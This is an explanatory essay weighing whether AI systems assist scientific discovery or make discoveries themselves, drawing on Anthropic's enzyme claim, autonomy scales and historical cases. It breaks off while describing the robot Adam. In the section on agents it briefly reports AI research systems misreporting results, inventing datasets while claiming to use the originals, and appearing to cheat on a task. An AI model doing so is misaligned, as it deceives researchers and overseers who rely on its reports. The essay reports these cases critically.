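# Does AI Help Scientists Make Discoveries, or Make Them Itself? The Views and the Evidence

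## What counts as a discovery, a tool and a discoverer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of scientific research. They search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, predict protein structures and draft proofs. Computers did some of this decades ago. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Recent systems can link many more steps together, so people disagree about whether researchers made a finding with a powerful tool or the machine made it.

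A discovery is a result that is new to public knowledge, correct, and recognised by others as answering or raising a question. A tool carries out a step that a researcher has specified, while the researcher chooses the question, selects among the results and interprets them. Most of the systems in dispute are language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and often trained further to reason, write code and use software. An agent is a language model set up to plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) places assistants, which respond to requests, and agents, which pursue goals, on a continuum.

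In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running on its language model, Claude, had found an odd arrangement of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. A string of short repeats sits next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), instead says that the agents helped with laboratory grunt work, which is not a discovery, and that AI companies should present such systems as tools, like microscopes and supercomputers.

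Several practical matters depend on which description people accept.

Credit is the most obvious issue. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that editorial bodies have ruled that an AI system cannot be an author because nobody can hold it accountable for errors, and that patent law faces a similar question about inventors. In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi accepts the ban on AI authors but proposes credit that rises with the system's role, from a mention in the methods section for a tool to a mandatory contributor section for an "autonomous discoverer". Caparelli Piochi worries that researchers hide the AI's part to keep the credit, and cites an estimate that puts AI use at 9–16% of computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024, with disclosure below 3%. Mathematicians can have the opposite temptation, because overstating what the AI did gains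 them publicity, according to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind.

Trust depends on it too, because readers who rely on a result need to know who checked it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that each paper name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. The enzyme announcement raised a different problem of trust. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), University of Copenhagen biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations, but Mestre has still stopped using Claude.

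Describing AI as a tool or as a discoverer also affects funding and investment. Caparelli Piochi wants funders to count building scientific AI systems the way they count building experimental apparatus, which makes sense if the systems are instruments. Investors reacted to the stronger description of AI as a discoverer. Shares of gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

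Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) quotes the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. If AI only speeds up researchers, their number and working hours still limit the pace, a limit that goes away if AI can do without them. Laboratories and experiments would still take time.

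### The stages of a discovery

Part of the disagreement comes from treating a discovery as a single act. Dividing it into stages makes it easier to see who did what. The table divides the enzyme case this way, based on accounts from Scripps News and the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

| Stage | What it involves | The enzyme case |
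|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Deciding what is worth finding out | Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases |
| Searching what is known | Going through papers, data and earlier results | 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours |
| Forming a hypothesis | Proposing an answer that could turn out wrong | One agent noticed the repeats beside the gene |
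| Testing it | Experiment, calculation or proof | Human scientists ran all the laboratory experiments |
| Selecting among outputs | Discarding most of the candidates | Agents cut 3,500 enzymes down to 20 |
| Verifying | Checking that the result is correct | A preprint is out; peer review has not happened |
| Interpreting | Working out what the result means | Nobody yet knows what the system does |
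| Acceptance by others | The field takes up the result as new and sound | In dispute |

In real research, people return to the hypothesis after a failed test, and selection happens at several of these stages. But separating the stages shows why both descriptions of the enzyme work sound reasonable. Someone who thinks the hard part is finding the pattern in a huge database will look at the rows where agents did the work. The biologists who objected think that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easy and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does, which is the row that is still empty.

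For King, an "AI Scientist" has to close the whole loop from existing knowledge to hypothesis to experiment and back to revised knowledge, and any break in the loop returns the system to "the status of a tool". This standard gives little credit to a system that does six stages out of eight. King has a stake in the question, since his own group built Adam, a laboratory robot that he describes as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) takes a more gradual approach. It proposes extending CRediT, the list of contributor roles that many journals print, so that authors would report the extent and autonomy of AI involvement at each stage.

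Originating an argument and verifying it are separate stages, though people often confuse them. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) gives the example of a lemma, an intermediate result on which a larger proof rests. If an AI system supplied the lemma, the lemma remains an AI-assisted contribution even after the authors have checked it thoroughly. If the authors wrote the rest of the proof themselves but never checked the lemma, nobody has verified the theorem as a whole.

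Mathematicians can also hand some verification to a computer. In formal verification, someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, which leaves no step implicit, and a program checks it line by line. A proof that passes is correct as stated, but the check does not establish that the statement is the one people cared about, that it is important, or that the authors credited earlier work properly. Feng and colleagues give the need for proper credit as a reason humans must still answer for a paper.

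### Removing the AI, and removing the experts

Knowing who did each stage does not show how much each contribution mattered, and counting hours or lines of code can mislead badly. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a scientific software project in which an agent did most of the implementation and debugging. A supervising physicist spent far less time but redesigned the architecture, rejected a faulty calibration patch and identified the correct formula. The paper concludes that credit should follow "irreplaceability, not volume". This evidence comes from one project, and "irreplaceable" there means that no agent in the study could have made those interventions, though a later agent might.

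Irreplaceability is a claim about a counterfactual, that is, about what would have happened had one contributor been absent. Two counterfactuals are useful:

- Remove the AI. Would the researchers have reached the result, and how much later? If they would have got there eventually, and the AI could not have done it without them, the AI's contribution is *acceleration*.
- Remove the expert researchers. Would the AI have reached the result? If so, this is *replacement*.

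AI companies aim to build both tools and discoverers. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences*, for example, describes a goal of building tools that let researchers make discoveries and eventually having AI models make them "autonomously".

The answers combine in four ways, and each combination has an approximate example in work with Aletheia or its predecessors. Aletheia is a mathematics agent that Feng and colleagues built on Google's Gemini model.

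| | The AI would have got there without the experts | The AI would not have |
|---|---|---|
| **The researchers would have got there without the AI** | Either was enough. A Gemini model solved a problem whose answer the mathematicians who posed it already knew. | Acceleration. Mathematicians had a bound good enough for their paper, and Aletheia found a sharper one. |
| **The researchers would not have** | Replacement, with no human route in sight. Aletheia solved the general form of a problem that its authors had managed only in special cases. | Each needed the other. Aletheia outlined a strategy, and two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof. |

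The lower row is less certain than the upper one because we know that mathematicians had not solved a problem, but can only guess whether they would have. They might have asked a colleague in another field the following month. In the general problem above, Aletheia used algebraic combinatorics, which was unfamiliar to the people who posed the question but familiar to other mathematicians. Feng and colleagues ran one related experiment, in which they gave the same prompts to a different agent on the same underlying model. It failed on the general problem and on the crucial prompt behind the joint proof. So the choice of AI system mattered, but the experiment did not test what people could have done alone.

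A claim that AI replaces experts also has to specify which stages they are missing from. If the experts left after posing the question, Aletheia would still solve the general problem, but if they left a year earlier, the question might never come up.

The enzyme case shows how new facts can change an answer. Anthropic says the analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months, so the AI would have saved that much time at that stage. But if Mestre's unpublished work contains the same finding, as he says, then researchers had already reached it. Removing Anthropic's agents would not have delayed the discovery, though the public would have had to wait for him to publish.

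### Measuring autonomy and significance separately

Autonomy is the share of the decisions in a piece of research that a system makes without human intervention. Significance is how much the result matters to its field, regardless of how it was produced. A system can have little autonomy and still produce significant results, or the reverse. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has produced a database of more than 200 million structures, yet Caparelli Piochi places it at the lowest level of autonomy, as a tool. Aletheia solved several open problems with essentially no human help, but Feng and colleagues grade those results as having negligible novelty. News coverage tends to merge autonomy and significance, so that "the AI did it alone" comes across as "the AI did something important".

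King's scale covers autonomy only. He asks that people report significance apart from it, along with capability, generality, scale, reliability and risk.

| King's level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations or searches requested | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset | Define the task and interpret the result |
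| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates its model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Poses subsidiary questions and pursues them within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
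| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing that the discovery process requires |

Feng and colleagues use two axes, and they designed both for mathematics. A letter records who did the core work. H means that it was primarily human, with minor or auxiliary help from AI. C means that both sides contributed something essential. A means that the AI generated the core content without essential human intervention. A number then records significance:

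- 0: negligible novelty, at the level of a contest problem or a student exercise
- 1: a new result, but too slight for a professional research paper
- 2: publishable in a journal in good standing
- 3: a major advance, of the kind that the five leading general journals publish
- 4: a landmark of the kind that comes once in a generation

In an invented example, a mathematician asks an agent whether anyone can improve a known upper bound on the number of edges in a certain kind of network. The agent searches the literature, tests small cases by computer, abandons two approaches, and proves a better bound. The mathematician corrects a slip in a constant and writes the paper, and a specialist journal accepts it. This result is A2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. It is roughly Level 3 on King's, since the agent ran its own loop on a question that someone else had set.

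If the better bound settled a famous conjecture, the grade would rise to A3 or A4, but King's level would stay the same. If the agent had got stuck and the mathematician had supplied the key lemma, the work would be C2, and roughly Level 2 for King. If the agent had only mentioned an old paper, and that paper had given the mathematician the idea for the whole proof, Feng and colleagues would grade the work H, even though the research might not have happened without the AI. Their letter therefore shows whose mathematics is in the proof, not what would have happened without the AI.

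The example also shows that the two scales define "autonomous" differently. Feng and colleagues can award an A even when a human chose the question. On King's scale, choosing the important question is part of what separates Level 5 from the lower levels. A company could therefore accurately describe the same proof as "essentially autonomous" on Feng and colleagues' scale and as halfway up King's.

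Other scales add to the confusion because several use similar labels. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system, takes a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) places it at the top level, L4, because results feed back into the next step. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also has an L4, which it describes as a level that no system has reached, and puts The AI Scientist at L2 because people still have to judge whether the output is valid and new. *Autonomous Research Agents* also marks the levels that developers claimed for their own systems without an outside check. A level number therefore means little without the name of the scale and of whoever assigned it.

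### Four checks on a claim of autonomy

*AutoResearch AI* lists four things to establish when examining such claims, each of which guards against a particular mistake. People can use the list without first agreeing on a scale.

- **Task substitution:** which stages did the system actually carry out, and which did it merely speed up? Without this check, limited assistance passes for autonomy.
- **Decision authority:** who framed the problem, chose among branches, rejected results and decided when to stop? A long automated run can conceal a good deal of human steering.
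- **Workflow closure:** do the stages form a connected loop, or are they strong separate pieces that people join together? Skill at one stage is easy to mistake for the ability to do the whole.
- **Responsibility retention:** who answers for unsupported claims and for corrections afterwards? Claims of autonomy can outrun the arrangements for dealing with errors.

The enzyme work gives a mixed result. Agents did the searching and shortlisting, which would otherwise have taken an expert weeks or more, and Anthropic says they also decided which leads to pursue. But people wrote the instructions and performed every experiment, so the agents did not complete the research cycle on their own. Anthropic's scientists remained responsible for the work.

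That last answer would be the same if the agents had also run the laboratory. Feng and colleagues hold human authors responsible for the final paper even at grade A, and Caparelli Piochi requires a statement of human accountability even for an autonomous discoverer. Institutions currently assign responsibility only to people, so it is a poor guide to who, or what, did the work.

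## The view that AI is an instrument, as search engines and computers were

If only people can be held responsible for a result, it seems natural to class AI as laboratory equipment. On this view, an agent that proposes a drug or drafts a proof is a more capable tool of the same kind as the search engine, the computer and the microscope. Researchers got the credit for results they could not have reached without those tools.

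The view has prominent supporters. In May 2026, Nature published papers on two systems that generate and help test biological hypotheses, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Nature's editors wrote that the systems "were not working alone", under the headline "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". Both development teams also stressed that a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026). Some companies that build far more automated systems agree. Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind The AI Scientist, expects human scientists to "move up the food chain", according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*.

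These statements describe what the developers intended, and the view needs other arguments to support it. A system built to assist could still end up doing the decisive work, and developers have a reason to reassure the researchers they hope will use it.

### The arguments for calling AI a tool

One argument is that AI depends on what people already know. In *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?* (2026), Buccella, a philosopher at the University at Albany, points out that AI models do not learn directly from the world. People select the data, and in doing so construct the world in which the model operates. Buccella cites another philosopher, Emily Sullivan, who holds that a model succeeds as a scientific tool only if its predictions are strongly linked to established knowledge.

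Taken alone, this argument would also count against discoveries by human scientists, who depend on data and theories that other people supplied. A biologist who has never measured the structure of a protein can still discover something about proteins.

Buccella also argues that researchers create knowledge "through skilled practice, debate and agreed-upon standards", rather than just recording facts, and that social and political values inform those standards. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, similarly told Undark that a predictive model captures only "a small slice" of a practice with a long institutional history. On this account, a true sentence produced by a model becomes science only when a community argues over it and adopts it.

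This is a better argument, since a discovery does require recognition by others. But it shows only that people must do the recognising, not who or what can carry out the earlier stages. It would also be a reason not to credit any one human with a discovery.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed economies, but slowly, and people stayed in control of them. Three months later, in *Could AI slow science?*, they warned that many headlines about AI discoveries are exaggerated and may give AI the main role when it was "one tool among many".

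Their reason is that solving a problem also builds human understanding, which a field needs to correct its mistakes, train newcomers and find its next questions. They compare getting the answer without the understanding to taking a forklift to the gym. They make an exception for work such as weather forecasting or materials synthesis, where a practical outcome may be all that anyone wants.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discusses AI as if it were much like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders it disputes were predicting what very different future systems would do. This is a fair limit on the argument, because claims about what AI contributes to a result need rechecking as the systems change, though claims about what research is for may hold for any system. The historical cases show what people meant by "tool" before the present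 dispute began.

### Search engines and what scientists read

A search engine such as Google Scholar returns a ranked list of documents that other people wrote. Researchers write the query, decide what to read and work out what it means, and they don't list the search engine as an author of their papers.

That doesn't make the tool neutral. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), by the University of Chicago sociologist James Evans, tested whether citations changed as more back issues of journals came online. It used a database of 34 million articles, with their citations from 1945 to 2005 and the online availability of journals from 1998 to 2005. It measured the age of the cited articles, the number of different articles and journals cited, and how heavily citations concentrated on a few of them.

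Evans found that as more journal issues came online, scientists cited more recent work and fewer distinct articles, and a larger share of their citations went to a small set of articles. His explanation was that leafing through printed volumes exposes readers to papers they were not looking for, while search and hyperlinks take them quickly to whatever their colleagues already favour. He thought the shift to online reading might speed up consensus and narrow the range of ideas that scientists build on.

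Later studies cast doubt on the result. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009), found that citations in four broad areas of scholarship were becoming more evenly spread across papers. Verstak and colleagues, who worked on Google Scholar, reported in *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014) that the share of citations going to articles at least ten years old had grown since 1990. These studies track long-run trends and do not isolate the effect of a journal going online, so they do not strictly refute Evans, but they make it hard to claim that search has narrowed science overall. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless think that search tools such as Google Scholar concentrate attention on papers that are already famous, and that AI could make this worse.

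The instrument view does not depend much on who is right. Even if Evans is right that search engines changed which ideas scientists built on, scientists still treated search engines as tools. A large influence on research is therefore not enough to make something a discoverer.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Searching the literature can also produce a new hypothesis. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed this in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in response to cold or stress. Swanson's reasoning went as follows:

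1. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients tended to have thicker blood, platelets that clumped together more readily, and blood vessels that constricted too easily.
2. Papers on dietary fish oil, which came from a different group of researchers, reported that it made blood less viscous, reduced the clumping of platelets and affected how vessels constrict.
3. Swanson searched for papers that connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome and found none. The two groups hardly cited each other.
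4. He inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

Both halves of the argument were already in print, but nobody had put them together. King draws the general lesson that hypotheses can be implicit in the published literature without anyone noticing them, because nobody can read it all.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in a small trial, *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (1989), which partly supported it. They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks, without telling them which, and measured how long the patients could keep their hands in cold water before an attack began. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause. In 5 of the 11 such patients who took it, the researchers could not bring on an attack at one of the follow-up visits, compared with 1 of the 9 who took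 olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

A bibliographic database only retrieved papers and helped show that nobody had made the link. Swanson noticed the connection and judged it plausible, doctors tested it, and Swanson got the credit for the hypothesis. He and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later developed Arrowsmith, software that lists the terms two sets of papers have in common so that the user can decide which might be meaningful. If an AI agent today read both sets of papers and proposed fish oil unprompted, it would be doing Swanson's part of the 1986 work, and the search-engine comparison would no longer fit that stage.

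### A proof that nobody can check by hand

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. It was an open problem for more than a century until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

The proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and takes the smallest of them. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring regions and showed that every relevant map must contain at least one. They then had to show that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that if a map contains it, and every smaller map needs only four colours, then four colours are enough for that map too. The smallest five-colour map must contain one of these arrangements, so four colours would be enough for it. This contradicts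 the assumption that it needs five, which means no such map exists.

In the proof of the four-color theorem, the computer did the reducibility checks, which took more than 1,000 hours. The general strategy was decades old and came from other mathematicians. Appel and Haken worked out how to make the list of configurations short enough for the machines of the time. They received the credit for the theorem, along with John Koch, who helped with the programming.

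People argued about whether this was a proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that a mathematician must be able to go through all of a proof and see that it works, which nobody could do here. He said that accepting the theorem meant accepting something like an experimental result, because it relied on a machine having run correctly. Others answered that mathematicians already accepted some very long proofs that no one person had checked, and that people make mistakes in long calculations too.

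Later work reduced the doubts about correctness. In 1997, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements and still needed a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal verification in the proof system Coq, so readers now have to trust one small, well-tested checking program instead of a lot of special-purpose code. Tymoczko's point still partly applies, but most mathematicians regard the theorem as proved.

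William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, put the controversy down to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" more than to doubts about correctness, in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote. From thousands of successful checks, a mathematician can learn that the theorem is true but very little about why. Thurston also recalled that other mathematicians left foliations, a branch of geometry, after he proved many of its main results. He did not think they had run out of interesting questions. Narayanan and Kapoor partly blame a system that gives credit for theorems and little for helping others to understand them.

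Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem supports the instrument view in one respect, because it shows that a machine can do a part of the work that no human could do, or even check, without anyone calling it the discoverer. But Appel and Haken later recalled that their program, after several years of improvements, began to combine the tricks they had given it in ways they had not expected, and that some of its approaches were cleverer than theirs. The question of whether machines choose their own steps is therefore older than language models.

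### The people whose job was to compute

Before "computer" meant a machine, it was the job title of people who carried out long calculations by hand for scientific projects, often in large groups. In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of producing new mathematical tables into three levels. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and several dozen workers did the additions and subtractions. From the 1930s, the aeronautical laboratory at Langley, Virginia, which later became part of NASA, hired many women to process data from wind tunnels and flight tests.

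Electronic machines ended the job of human computer over the middle decades of the twentieth century. Some of these workers moved to the new equipment, including the first programmers of ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Engineers and scientists still supplied the problems and formulas, and they still received most of the credit.

A tool can put a whole class of research workers out of a job even if it leaves the discoverers in place, which complicates the reassurance that often comes with the instrument view. Whether that happens depends on how much of the job consists of steps that someone else has specified. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Undark that AI scientists make him uneasy because generating hypotheses and reading the literature are what he does.

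Some human computers also made discoveries that went beyond their assigned work. The Harvard College Observatory employed Henrietta Swan Leavitt for the routine task of finding variable stars on photographic plates and measuring their brightness. Her task did not require her to look for relationships in the data, but she noticed that the brighter variable stars in a small companion galaxy of the Milky Way took longer to complete a cycle. The observatory's director, Edward Pickering, signed the 1912 circular announcing this relation, but stated in its first sentence that Leavitt had prepared the findings. Astronomers later used the relation to measure distances between galaxies.

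### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Finding the shape of a single protein by experiment can take months or years. Earlier programs had made progress at predicting shapes, but they were rarely accurate enough to replace an experiment.

AlphaFold depended on a good deal of human work. People had recognised the problem by the early 1970s. Over the following decades, experimentalists worked out well over 100,000 structures and placed them in a public database. AlphaFold's developers designed the model, trained it on those structures and decided what would count as success. King, a strong advocate of automated science, agrees that a predictive model like this falls short of scientific autonomy, because its problem, training data and measure of success come from humans. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken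 system* similarly notes that AI's successes in fields from protein biology to nuclear fusion all came from systems that people had designed for specific scientific problems.

AlphaFold's contribution also differed from the computer's in the four-colour proof. It learned how to get from a sequence to a shape from training examples, rather than following rules that people had written. So a program can still be a tool when nobody has spelled out its procedure, as long as people set the task and can test the output against experiments.

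The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for their work on AlphaFold. Defenders of the instrument view can cite this award to the program's builders, but it is weak evidence because the science prizes go only to people, so the Academy did not consider the program and reject it. Hardly anyone objected to the builders getting the credit, which is stronger evidence. The prize also honoured them for making an instrument, and the biologists who later used AlphaFold to answer their own questions have a separate claim to credit.

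Buccella goes further and says that AlphaFold does not provide new knowledge on its own, but only allows existing information to be analysed more efficiently. But a correct structure for a protein that nobody had measured is new information. This is compatible with the instrument view, since telescopes also reveal things that nobody had seen.

It is harder to decide whether AlphaFold counts as acceleration. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Hassabis describing it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", which matches 200 million structures at about five years each. A laboratory might eventually have determined any one of these structures, but it would never have determined all of them, which makes it harder to say that AlphaFold only saved time.

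Predicting a protein's structure also differs from explaining why it folds that way. In *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan warned the offices of two US senators that accurate predictions can create an illusion of understanding. Their example is the old Earth-centred model of the heavens, which predicted the planets' motions well for centuries. A researcher who wants to explain the folding still has to work out why it happens, using AlphaFold's output as evidence.

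### Whether the comparison extends to agents

A search engine returns what someone has written, and a calculator follows a given procedure. An AI agent breaks its goal into subtasks, chooses software, writes and runs code, inspects the results and, as King describes, alters its plan. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the underlying models now also work through a problem in extended steps, exploring and revising before they commit to an answer. The researcher may never see most of the approaches the system tried.

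AI research systems may misreport what they did, which limits how far a user can rely on their output. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two such systems on data with added noise that made near-perfect accuracy impossible. One of them, a later version of The AI Scientist, reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%. According to Undark, both systems sometimes appeared to invent a dataset, analyze it, and report that they had used the original. The study had not yet been peer reviewed. A badly made telescope also distorts an image, but its owner can measure the distortion and correct for it. Shah proposes that journals audit the logs and code that these systems produce, which is closer to supervising a junior colleague than to calibrating an instrument.

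Agents also don't meet the strict definition of a tool when they choose among results themselves, as Anthropic's agents did when they drew up their shortlist of enzymes.

Supporters of the instrument view can reply that a system is still an instrument if people set its question and judge its answer, however freely it chooses the steps in between. A satellite navigation system picks every turn and finds a new route when a road is closed, but the driver decides where to go. Similarly, Appel and Haken's program in the 1970s remained their program even though it combined its own tricks.

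Reports that agents chose freely sometimes prove weaker when examined, which also supports the reply. In May 2026, Google said that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, noticed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long by Google's own account. Google had also rerun the task with added safeguards after the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier attempt, and it did not define what counted as human intervention. Much of what looked like the agents' own planning may have been in the instructions. The critics accept, however, that the demonstration adds to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help on certain kinds of tasks.

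The main weakness of the reply is that it also describes many human researchers. Doctoral students often get their question from a supervisor, who also judges the answer, yet nobody calls them instruments when they solve it. Supporters of the view need to explain why working on a set question makes an AI system a tool when it doesn't make a student one. They could say that the student understands the result or can be held responsible for it, but then their argument would rest on understanding or responsibility, not on who set the question.

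The reply also needs to be open to refutation, or it becomes a decision to use the word "instrument" whatever happens. The following findings, taken together, would count against it:

- People gave the system a broad field to work in and no particular question.
- The system settled on a question that specialists had not posed, and they later agreed that it was worth asking.
- It picked out the important result from its own output and explained correctly what the result meant, before an expert had looked.
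- Outsiders could inspect the full record, including the failed runs, and confirm that experts had not steered the work or chosen one success from hundreds of attempts.

One such case might be luck, so it would have to happen more than once. A system that introduced a new concept would be more convincing still. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly but would never have discovered radio, because current AI predicts well within existing frameworks and does not replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an experiment consistent with this, in which Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model became very good at predicting orbits but did not arrive at the law of gravity behind them. That result concerns one model trained for prediction, and it does not show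 that an agent able to run experiments and revise its hypotheses would fail in the same way.

Buccella would probably not change her mind even if all of this happened, because she thinks the authority of science depends on human life and shared human purposes. No experiment could refute that, because it is a claim about what deserves to be called science. A laboratory director couldn't learn from it whether the work would continue if the scientists left.

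Leavitt's case shows roughly how these conditions could be met. Her employer had assigned her to make measurements, and she found a relation that changed astronomy. Anthropic's enzyme agents partly met the conditions, but people had chosen the family of enzymes to search, and the agents did not explain what they had found.

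## The view that machines already make discoveries

Some researchers think that machines have already made discoveries. They judge a machine's work by the same standard as a person's, so if a biologist would get credit for a discovery after taking the same steps and reaching the same result, they credit the machine with one too.

King is a leading defender of this view. He thinks science suits AI because it is abstract, like chess and Go, and because scientific problems rarely require much knowledge from outside their field. Nature also doesn't try to deceive an experimenter, as a rival in business or war might.

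King claims only that some machines have made discoveries, in fields that people chose for them. He describes the insights of The AI Scientist, which automates machine-learning papers, as largely incremental, and he says that no system yet matches a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth or open-ended autonomy.

King expects much more. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. King says that progress is "ahead of schedule", but this is hard to check because Nobel committees often wait decades before awarding a discovery the prize.

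AI companies have also begun to credit results to their models, as Anthropic did with its enzyme system. OpenAI credited an internal version of its Astra model with solving ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, according to the software developer Simon Willison's link blog (2026). In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown predicts that within a year models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields". These companies sell the models, so the individual results are better evidence than the predictions.

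### BACON and Kepler's third law

The idea that a program could discover a scientific law is about as old as the personal computer. From the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed BACON, a program that looked for laws in tables of numbers. It relied on a few simple rules:

- If a quantity stays constant, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
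- If one quantity rises as another falls, calculate their product.

These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P). The table gives distances in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
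| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

1. D and P rise together, so the program calculates the ratio D/P.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P².
4. D³/P² is the same for all three planets to within about 0.1%, so it proposes that D³/P² is constant.

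This is Kepler's law that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance. The program needs no knowledge of planets or gravity.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that people had chosen the variables and the data. Kepler spent years on the problem, while BACON needed only a short calculation, and they argued that the difference lay in what the program was given. Kepler had to work out that distances and periods were the quantities to compare, and he had also tried to explain the planets' orbits with regular solids and musical harmonies. BACON was given only the data on distances and periods.

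Simon replied that human discoverers also start from what others give them. Kepler relied heavily on observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Simon also thought finding a problem was a kind of problem-solving, which other programs could model. He and Deepak Kulkarni wrote KEKADA (1988), which simulated the biochemist Hans Krebs's work on how the body makes urea. KEKADA proposed its own experiments and followed up unexpected results.

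Simon tested part of his reply on people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law, using rules of thumb much like BACON's. Qin and Simon concluded that this kind of discovery needs no creative process beyond ordinary problem-solving.

The experiment also helps Simon's critics. If ordinary people can find the law once they have the two columns, the hard part was probably getting to the columns. BACON also did not discover anything new to public knowledge, because Kepler had published the law in 1619. King agrees that the rediscovery was not the important thing, and thinks BACON mattered because it broke part of the process of discovery into steps a machine could perform.

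### Adam, the robot scientist

King and his colleagues built Adam, a laboratory robot that had to find something new. They described its work in *The Automation of Science* (2009).

Adam studied the metabolism of baker's yeast. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions take place in yeast, but for some of the enzymes responsible they did not know which gene carried the instructions. Adam went through these "orphan" enzymes as follows:

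1. It looked up genes that produce the same enzyme in other organisms.
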